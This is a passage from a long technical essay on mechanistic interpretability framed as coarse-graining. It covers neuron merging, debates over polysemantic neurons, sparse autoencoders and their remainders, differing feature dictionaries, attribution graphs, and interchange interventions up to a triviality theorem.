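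Prabhakar finds the smallest network that this method allows by partition refinement, which splits a group of neurons whenever their biases, activation functions or total incoming weights differ. The algorithm only has to sort the neurons, not the microstates. Its running time grows roughly with the number of connections multiplied by the number of neurons in the reduced network. The main limitation is that, as Prabhakar notes, many networks have few neurons that meet the exact condition.

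### Renumbering and rescaling

Even without duplicates, many different sets of weights give the same function. We can reorder the neurons in a hidden layer, keeping each neuron's connections attached to it, and the output stays the same. A layer of 240 neurons has 240! orderings, which is about 4 × 10⁴⁶⁸. For a ReLU neuron, we can also multiply the incoming weights and bias by any positive number c, which multiplies the activation by c, and then divide the outgoing weights by c to cancel the change.

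If we train a network and a renumbered copy on the same data with the usual methods, they remain renumbered copies of each other. So, by the symmetry argument that Rosas used for the urn, a description that ignores the order of the neurons is closed under training. A description that ignores rescaling generally isn't, because rescaled copies can learn at different speeds, as the weights (1, 1) and (2, 1/2) did in the two-weight network.

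Prabhakar's condition compares weights directly, so it doesn't merge neurons that are rescaled copies of each other. Suppose the second neuron in our example had incoming weights and a bias twice as large as the first's. Its activation would always be 2z, and the pair would send 3z + 5 × 2z = 13z to the next layer. One neuron with an outgoing weight of 13 could replace them, but Prabhakar's condition would keep them separate.

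### Merging neurons that are only similar

Prabhakar also allows merges between neurons whose biases and total incoming weights differ by at most a tolerance δ. The closure error, by contrast, measures a difference between outcomes. In one example, two neurons have incoming weights of 0.8 and 1.0 from a single input, and δ is 0.2. The merged neuron can take either weight, so there are two possible reduced networks.

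There may be no single best way to group the neurons, as with any partition refinement that allows a tolerance. In the example, a third neuron could merge with the second but not with the first.

To limit the damage, Prabhakar bounds how far the merged network's activations can be from the original ones. If the gap before a layer is at most ε, the gap after it is at most aε + b. The factor a is the number of neurons in the previous layer, times the largest weight, times the most that the activation function can stretch a difference (1 for ReLU). The term b is the new error from merging, which is proportional to δ and also depends on the number of groups and the size of the activations. Over k layers, the proof gives a total of

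b × ((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1).

The published statement of the theorem has 2/a where the proof gives 2a.

With 100 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.1, a is 10. After four layers the bound is 8,421b, and each further layer multiplies it by about 20. Real errors would usually be much smaller, partly because some weights are smaller than the largest. The bound holds for every input of a given size but is too loose to be useful for a wide, deep network. Prabhakar left experiments on large networks for later work.

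### Why researchers returned to single neurons

Neurons can be merged exactly without anyone understanding what they do. Interpretability researchers also want units they can describe in words, and for several years most thought neurons were unsuitable. Many neurons respond to apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders to find better units.

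In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was necessary. They gave Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 8B a grammar task in which "The parents" should be followed by "are" and "The parent" by "is". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb. On 40 new pairs, they left the highest-ranked neurons unchanged and fixed all the others at their average activations.

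Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. Arora and colleagues measure

faithfulness = (m with the chosen neurons − m with none)/(m with all neurons − m with none),

after averaging each m over the sentences. A faithfulness of 1 means that the chosen neurons reproduce the full model's average preference. They also did the reverse, fixing the chosen neurons and leaving the rest free, to check that the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, where the same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts twice. Sparse autoencoder features needed circuits of about the same size.

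Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because researchers had counted each number in an MLP's output as a neuron. An MLP computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them to produce that output. Using the output numbers instead of the activations made circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest that activations work better because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, whereas nothing comparable singles out the individual output numbers. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

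This experiment tests consistency by comparing the full calculation with a simplified one that treats all but about 200 neurons as constants. The test is limited because it covers only one grammatical choice and averages scores across sentences, so a score that is too high on one sentence can cancel one that is too low on another.

### One job per neuron

In October 2026 Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped to establish the earlier view of polysemantic neurons and now argued that it was mostly wrong. Neurons in many current models can take large negative as well as large positive values, so Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have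 two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to do several things started with one concept and picked up related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated.

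The essay also reports an experiment on InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence. After changes to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for particular cars. This looks like coarse-graining, but to confirm it we would need to map the large network's car neurons to the small network's single one, and check that the two networks then behave consistently.

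The 90 per cent figure measures readability, and it depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says that the figure changes with the threshold below which one ignores activations, and presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) finds that even the neurons most relevant to a concept respond to other concepts too, but that different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes. Recording only whether such a neuron is active would miss this distinction.

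*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations of AlexNet, an image model from 2012, than principal components did. Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most. This result may not carry over to newer models if Cammarata is right about architecture.

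### Removing weak activations

Goodfire's more technical follow-up to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. A reply to Goodfire's work, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), puts the number of neurons kept at 320 of 4,096 per layer for each token.

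This is mainly a result about sparsity. It also compares a simplified calculation's outputs with the original ones, but only through an average, which can hide large errors on a few tokens. The 320 neurons also change from token to token, and finding the strongest ones requires computing all the activations first, so the procedure doesn't supply a smaller theory that can run by itself.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, and tested the descriptions in several ways, including two tests of readability. In one, another model used the descriptions to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In the other, new text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

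A third test comes closer to checking consistency, because it compares the effects of the description with those of the real neuron. The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had guessed from the description. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that they judged repairable. The test doesn't show how well the model would work if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, because the remaining errors could cancel or accumulate.

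We can't settle this by readability alone, because a clear description of a neuron can leave out something the network uses. In the earlier network that finds the larger of p and q, one neuron is active exactly when p is larger, but the network also uses the size of the difference.

### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a consistent effect. When it is active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore examines what neurons add as well as what activates them. In one Llama model, a neuron is active for both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and the neuron adds "John"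 in both cases.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This measures readability, and a neuron can have different uses at different times without counting towards the 1 per cent. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, though these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

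Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried using neurons for safety work. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as methods that need training. Neurons are useful tools here even if they don't form a closed theory, because a detector only has to pick out the right texts.

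### Larger models need more neurons per token

Goodfire's 2.9 per cent result came from one model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and found the smallest share of each model's neurons that kept the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. This share fell as the models grew in all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

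| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The reply also casts doubt on how sparse Goodfire's own model is. Besides the experts that the router chooses, it has an always-on shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. With that expert counted, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. A rule that instead ranks all the active neurons together keeps 12 per cent for the same rise in loss.

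In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When they sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They had not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

These results measure sparsity, so they don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job. A network could use all its neurons on every token even if each had one main job. inneratom-ai planned a separate study of that claim. But even if every neuron has a clear description, an account of how the largest Gemma 3 model handles a single token would have to cover about 286,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 because they asked about one choice between two verbs. As with partition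 refinement, the detail we need depends on the question. To describe more of a network's behaviour in a way a person can follow, we would need to group the neurons into larger units.

Neurons may also be good units for only part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models without spare capacity compress information in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. One reason is that the residual stream needs compression much more. Another is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference between concepts. If this is right, we could describe an MLP neuron by neuron, but would need different units for the information that passes between layers.

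## Features: describing activations by learned directions

Linsefors argues that the residual stream compresses information more than the MLP neurons do. If so, its individual numbers will be poor units for describing it. The main alternative is to describe an activation by its features, whose directions may involve every number in the activation.

### More features than dimensions

Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer stores more features than its activation has numbers, or dimensions. As *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) notes, the features' directions then can't all be at right angles to each other.

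Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers, and the layer represents three features: French, legal and poetry. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength.

To read a feature's strength, we multiply the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, add the results, and replace a negative total with zero. If only French is active, with strength 1, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. But if French and legal both have strength 1, their readings are only 0.5 each. If all three features have strength 1, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as for a text with none of them. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

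### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a large collection of activations, using ideas that Barez and colleagues trace to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation x̂:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)
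x̂ = W₂f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. It may remove only negative values, keep the k largest values (TopK), or remove everything below a threshold learned for each feature (JumpReLU). Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features),

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and λ sets how much sparsity matters. TopK needs no penalty, because k already limits the number of active features.

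Training uses no labels, so the autoencoder can separate only features that sometimes occur apart in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably tell them apart. For example, if every French text in the collection were a legal one, a single direction for "French legal text" would be enough.

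### Which activations become indistinguishable

Here x is the microstate, f is the macrostate and the encoder is Φ. The macrostate is usually a longer list than the microstate. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), for example, describes activations of 3,072 numbers with up to 131,072 features. This looks odd for a coarse-graining, but a longer list can still merge microstates.

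The example shows how. Let both W₁ and W₂ contain the three directions, let the constants be zero, and let σ remove negative values.

| Active features and strengths | Activation x | Feature list f | Reconstruction x̂ | Remainder x − x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French 0.75 | (0.75, 0) | (0.75, 0, 0) | (0.75, 0) | (0, 0) |
| French 1, legal 0.5 | (0.75, 0.43) | (0.75, 0, 0) | (0.75, 0) | (0, 0.43) |
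| French 1, poetry 0.5 | (0.75, −0.43) | (0.75, 0, 0) | (0.75, 0) | (0, −0.43) |
| French 1, legal 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | (0.25, 0.43) |

The first three activations have the same feature list, as does every point on the line between the second and the third. This line is a cell of Φ. Someone who sees only the list can't tell a French contract from a French poem, because that difference is now in the remainder.

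Stricter versions of σ merge more activations. With a threshold of 0.5, a text whose French feature has strength 0.4 gets the same list as a text with no features. With TopK and k = 1, the list keeps only the largest reading.

In the last row, by contrast, the encoder loses no information, because no other activation has the list (0.5, 0.5, 0). The decoder still returns only half the activation, so a large remainder can mean that the decoder is inaccurate rather than that the list is missing information.

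In the ideal case, there is no coarse-graining. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most K features, and no combination of up to 2K directions cancels out. Two different lists then can't produce the same activation, because their difference would be a combination that does cancel out. Peng and colleagues use a slightly stronger form of this condition to show that the activation determines the list. Φ is then one-to-one, and the features are just a new, perhaps more readable, notation for the microstate.

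The same is true of any autoencoder if we keep the remainder, since x is always x̂ plus the remainder. The description becomes coarser only when we drop the remainder and use the list alone.

### The remainder as a test of consistency

Whether dropping the remainder does any harm depends on what the network does next. Suppose a ReLU neuron in the next layer has weights of 0 and 1, so its input is the second number. Its activation is 0.43 for the French contract and 0 for the French poem. The two texts have the same feature list, so no macro rule can predict this neuron's activation for both. A neuron with weights of 1 and 0 has an activation of 0.75 for both texts, and the remainder is irrelevant to it.

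In a language model, researchers test this by replacing x with x̂, running the rest of the network and checking how much worse its predictions become. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives a common score:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with x̂)/(loss with zeros − loss with x).

A score of 1 means the reconstruction does as well as the original activation, and 0 means it does no better than a list of zeros. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.915 with a dictionary of 768 features and 0.980 with 98,304.

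These scores look high partly because replacing a whole layer with zeros does so much damage. A stricter test compares the model with itself earlier in training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) cites a result in which an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer of GPT-4, and the model then predicted text only as well as it had after 10 per cent of its training compute. The last 90 per cent of training reduces the loss by a fairly small amount, so a reconstruction can recover nearly all the loss caused by zeroing the layer and still undo most of the training.

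Errors also build up across layers, as the earlier bound on the closure error suggests. *ReSAE* (2026) replaced four layers of the model Pythia-1.4B. When each reconstruction started from the original model's activation, the loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398. Replacing the layers in sequence, as a macro theory that runs by itself requires, was harder because the later autoencoders received activations that the earlier ones had already changed.

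The size of the remainder is a poor guide to how much it matters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders throughout Google's Gemma 3 models. The share of variation left unexplained was similar in the residual stream and in the outputs of the attention and MLP modules, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the loss more than replacing those outputs did. In *ReSAE*, a modified autoencoder reconstructed activations less accurately than a standard one but preserved the loss better when each layer started from the original activation.

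Loss can also mislead, because it measures how well the model predicts text, not whether its predictions have stayed the same. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports reconstructions that lowered the loss below the original model's, giving a loss recovered of 1.03. Such reconstructions may be useful, but a macro theory is not consistent with its micro theory if it predicts text better.

A better measure for our purpose is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero only if they are the same. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used it to compare transcoders with the MLP's own strongest neurons plus a learned linear correction. Transcoders are similar to autoencoders, but they predict an MLP's output from its input. The neurons reconstructed the output less accurately than the transcoders but changed the model's predictions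 less. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. To address this problem, McDougall and colleagues fine-tune some of their autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

All these scores are averages over text, so none of them limits the closure error δ.

### What the remainder contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the remainder has a lot of structure, which makes it harder to ignore than featureless noise. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, a linear function of the activation explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the remainder, and between 70 and 95 per cent of the variation in its squared size. The remainder is always some function of x, since the autoencoder is deterministic, but it is surprising that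 a linear function works so well.

Larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linearly predictable part of the remainder includes features the dictionary has not yet learned. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the part that isn't linearly predictable stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, when the number of active features was fixed. If this continues, enlarging the dictionary will never remove it. Each part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

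Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute about whether these errors are especially damaging. One researcher found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction raised the loss more than a random change of the same size. Later work found that the difference disappeared when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. A change in a random direction is probably too weak a comparison, since the network may hardly respond to changes in directions where its activations rarely vary.

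### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Leask and colleagues argue that autoencoders don't find a canonical set of units, although many researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the network's true features. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

Features often split as the dictionary grows. In one reported case, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features for letters, digits and encoded text. This looks like dividing a cell into smaller ones. Other changes only rename the cells. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary may have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one may have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both distinguish the same nine objects, but the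 larger dictionary needs only one active feature per object instead of two, so it incurs a lower sparsity penalty.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on a dictionary's 49,152 feature directions. It broke an "Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Overall, the parts it found explained 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time.

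Small dictionaries also leave things out. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in a smaller dictionary of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary reconstructed activations considerably worse where that phrase occurred.

Even fixing the dictionary size doesn't determine which features appear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each dictionary, the two runs shared only 30 per cent. For a smaller model and dictionary they shared 42 per cent, and with nine runs about 35 per cent of features still appeared in only one. Some of these had clear, accurate descriptions, so an easily interpreted feature won't necessarily appear in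 another run.

Good reconstruction doesn't show this either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well, but only 2 per cent of its features closely matched those of the 500-million-token one. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29 per cent.

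Part of the disagreement between runs comes from a few tokens that, in many models, have an enormous activation along one direction. A standard autoencoder may use 63 of its 64 active features there. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the overlap among the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent, and reconstruction improved.

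### Do features need to be unique?

One reply is that they don't. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. In simpler systems, the choice of a macro theory also depended on the question. Ghosh and colleagues' results support this reply, since autoencoders with few matching features were about equally good at picking out chosen concepts.

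How well this reply works depends on what we want to use the features for. Someone who needs a detector for harmful requests can use any dictionary that contains a good one. But Paulo and Belrose also quote a more ambitious hope of listing every feature in a model to check that the model "will never lie". A useful but incomplete dictionary can't support such a claim, because it may be missing the relevant feature.

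A second reply is that the dictionaries differ less than they appear to. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75 per cent of the time, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the unstable features had little effect on the model's loss, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Taken together, the unstable features from one run covered much the same region of activation space as those from another. The researchers compare this to choosing different axes for the same space.

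If we kept exact coordinates, changing the axes would only rename the macrostates. But an autoencoder sets small readings to zero, and which readings are small depends on the axes. If we rotate all three directions in our example by 60 degrees, they still cover the same plane, but the French contract now gives (0.75, 0, 0) and the French poem gives (0, 0, 0.75). The rotated dictionary therefore separates two activations that the original merged. Two dictionaries can cover the same region and still be different coarse-grainings.

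Peng and colleagues go further and defend the idea of true features. They prove that if a network's activations are sparse sums of features, in rich enough combinations, the dictionary of true features is the only efficient one. Any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features as the true one for some activations. They also prove that, under further assumptions, a dictionary that is too small still finds the most common true features, so these features should reappear in larger dictionaries.

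Their experiments on two models that represent texts as lists of numbers fit this prediction. About 70 per cent of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Between 26 and 59 per cent of features matched across dictionaries trained on different data. Some broad features, such as one for words beginning with "a", faded as the dictionary grew and later returned. This dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest ones, which suggests that some splitting comes from too strict a limit on active features.

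These results can be reconciled with those of Paulo and Belrose, because a common core of features can persist while most of a large dictionary varies. Seventy per cent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, which is only 2 per cent of the largest dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders show the same pattern across random starts. As the dictionary grew from 32,000 to a million features, the number of shared features rose from 9,800 to 22,000, but their share of the dictionary fell from about 30 to 2 per cent. Most of the shared features in the smallest dictionary closely matched single neurons, compared with only about half in the largest.

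Even if true features exist, an autoencoder may not find them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested this on a network built so that every MLP output is a sparse sum of 8,192 known directions. The autoencoders had exactly that many features, so a perfect dictionary was possible. But the average similarity between the true and learned directions was only 0.37 to 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match.

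### From a list of features to a macro rule

Even a perfect dictionary would give us only the macrostates. We would still need the rule F that predicts the next layer's features from the present ones. One such rule is always available. Let S be the first layer's decoder, E the network's own calculation and Φ₂ the next layer's encoder. Then we can set

F(f) = Φ₂(E(S(f))).

This rule decodes the features, runs the original network for a layer and encodes the result. It is exact only if the remainder doesn't affect the next list of features. It also doesn't simplify anything, because every step still uses the full micro rule. A macro theory that a person could follow would have to describe directly how the features affect each other.

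The directions alone don't determine these effects. The two neurons we attached to the example receive the same three features but respond differently to them, since one reads the first number and the other reads the second. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate several questions that are easy to confuse: whether information is present, whether the network uses it, what a component does with it, and how the components depend on one another. A feature dictionary mainly helps answer the first question.

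Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and both make green-related words more likely. Suppressing the first changed a model's answer about the colour of grass from "green" to "red". Suppressing the second did not affect that answer, but it changed the model's answer about green's hex value (the code web pages use for a colour) to the code for blue. The first feature affected features for naming colours, while the second mostly affected later features for hex codes.

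To see whether these connections help in general, Anthropic's researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the model's answer to a given question. Another model ranked the features in each group. Always ranking the right feature first would score 0, and guessing would score 0.5. This second model scored 0.457 when it was given only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, and 0.355 when it was also given the words each feature promoted and the later features it affected. Most of the improvement came from the later features, but it still often chose wrongly.

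## Circuits and algorithms: testing a high-level account by intervention

A dictionary of features gives us macrostates, but we still need a rule F for how one macrostate leads to the next. Circuits and algorithms are proposals for that rule. A circuit picks out the neurons or features that perform a task and the connections between them. An algorithm describes the task as a series of steps, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", without referring to neurons.

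Either kind of account can predict every output correctly and still be wrong about how the network computes it, just as the theory that the lamp follows wire 2 was wrong about the wiring. Researchers therefore change activations inside the network and check whether the output changes as the account predicts.

### Copying a partial sum from one run to another

Suppose a network outputs the sum of three numbers, a, b and c. We think it first computes s = a + b and then adds c, and that its first hidden neuron holds s. We can test this with an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (5, 4, 8).

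1. Run the network on the source and record the first neuron's activation.
2. Run the network on the base, but replace that neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Make the same change in the algorithm. The source gives s = 9 and the base gives c = 3, so the algorithm predicts 12.
4. Compare the network's output with 12.

The table applies the test to three networks. Each has two hidden neurons, which pass on their sums unchanged, and each adds correctly on every input.

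| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | Output after copying neuron 1 | Output after copying neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a + b | c | neuron 1 + neuron 2 | 12 | 11 |
| B | a | b + c | neuron 1 + neuron 2 | 10 | 13 |
| C | 0.6s + 0.8c | 0.8s − 0.6c | 1.4 × neuron 1 + 0.2 × neuron 2 | 16.64 | 6.36 |

Network A passes, but network B fails whichever neuron we copy, because it never computes a + b. One pair of inputs isn't enough, though. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, the algorithm again predicts 12, and copying neuron 2 in network B happens to give 1 + 11 = 12.

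Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests, run on many pairs of inputs, in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The tests use only activations that the network produces on some input, and they check only the final output.

### Searching for variables that several neurons share

Network C also fails the test, although it contains the partial sum s. Both neurons carry part of s, which equals 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2, and c equals 0.8 × neuron 1 − 0.6 × neuron 2. If we convert the activations to these coordinates, replace s with 9, leave c at 3 and convert back, the activations become 7.8 and 5.4 and the output is 12.

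Distributed alignment search looks for such coordinates automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm and decides how many new coordinates each of its variables may occupy. Training then adjusts the change of coordinates, called the alignment map, until interchange interventions give the outputs the algorithm predicts. The network's weights stay fixed. In the original method, the map is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and researchers measure its accuracy on pairs of inputs not used to train it.

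Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a case where this was necessary. A network had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The correct answer is "same" if both pairs match or both are mismatched. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two answers. Researchers could not match this algorithm's variables to separate groups of neurons, but a rotation was enough to find the variables.

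Even a perfect score doesn't show the order in which a network performs its steps. Suppose network D has three hidden neurons that hold a, b and c, and its output adds all three at once. We can choose coordinates in which one number is proportional to a + b, and swapping that number always gives the right answer. The same is true if we choose coordinates in which one number is proportional to b + c. Network D therefore gets perfect scores for both "add a and b first" and "add b and c first", although it does neither.

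### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Distributed alignment search requires a proposed algorithm, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does. In the Anthropic study *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead build a circuit from learned features.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a set of sparse features that approximate the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention modules. The replacement model is a macro theory that can run by itself, so we can compare its predictions with the original model's.

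For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement matched the original's most likely next token in 50 per cent of cases. The sample included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded easy cases. Larger transcoders did better, and cross-layer ones beat transcoders trained separately for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues note that errors can compound across layers, as they can when autoencoders replace several layers in sequence.

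To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. It adds back the transcoder's errors on that prompt and fixes the attention patterns at their values from the original run. Its outputs match the original model's exactly, but adding back the errors guarantees this for any set of features, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. Because attention is fixed, the strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

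In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for producing their first letters, and from there to a feature for producing "DAG". "National" has very little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the method doesn't explain.

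The real test is whether the graph predicts how the original model responds to changes. The researchers pushed activations along a feature's direction and measured the effect on other features and on the output. They describe the results as "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations. This supports the main paths, but a small closure error would be a stronger result because it would require the sizes of the effects to match too.

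An attribution graph also applies to only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a curve near a single point, which can become inaccurate further away. The graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

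### The triviality argument

Interventions are supposed to exclude accounts that match the outputs by accident. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that interchange interventions can't do this if the alignment map may be any reversible function. Their theorem has five premises:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text.
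2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

It follows that every algorithm for the task passes every interchange intervention on the network, under some alignment map.

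The proof builds the map one layer at a time. The second premise ensures that the activations identify the input, so the map can run the algorithm on that input and store the value of the algorithm's variable in one new coordinate. The other coordinates keep a record of the input. An interchange intervention then combines the variable's value from the source with the record of the base. The map must turn this combination back into activations, and the third premise allows it to be defined so that those activations make the network give the predicted output.

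Network D, which only adds, shows something similar. An absurd algorithm could first compute the product p = a × b and then output a + b + c + p − ab. Normally p and ab cancel, so the algorithm gives the correct sum. But if we run it on the base (1, 2, 3) and replace p with 20, its value for the source (5, 4, 8), the algorithm predicts 6 + 20 − 2 = 24.

If a is always positive, we can replace the activations (a, b, c) with the coordinates

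(ab, a + b + c − ab, a).

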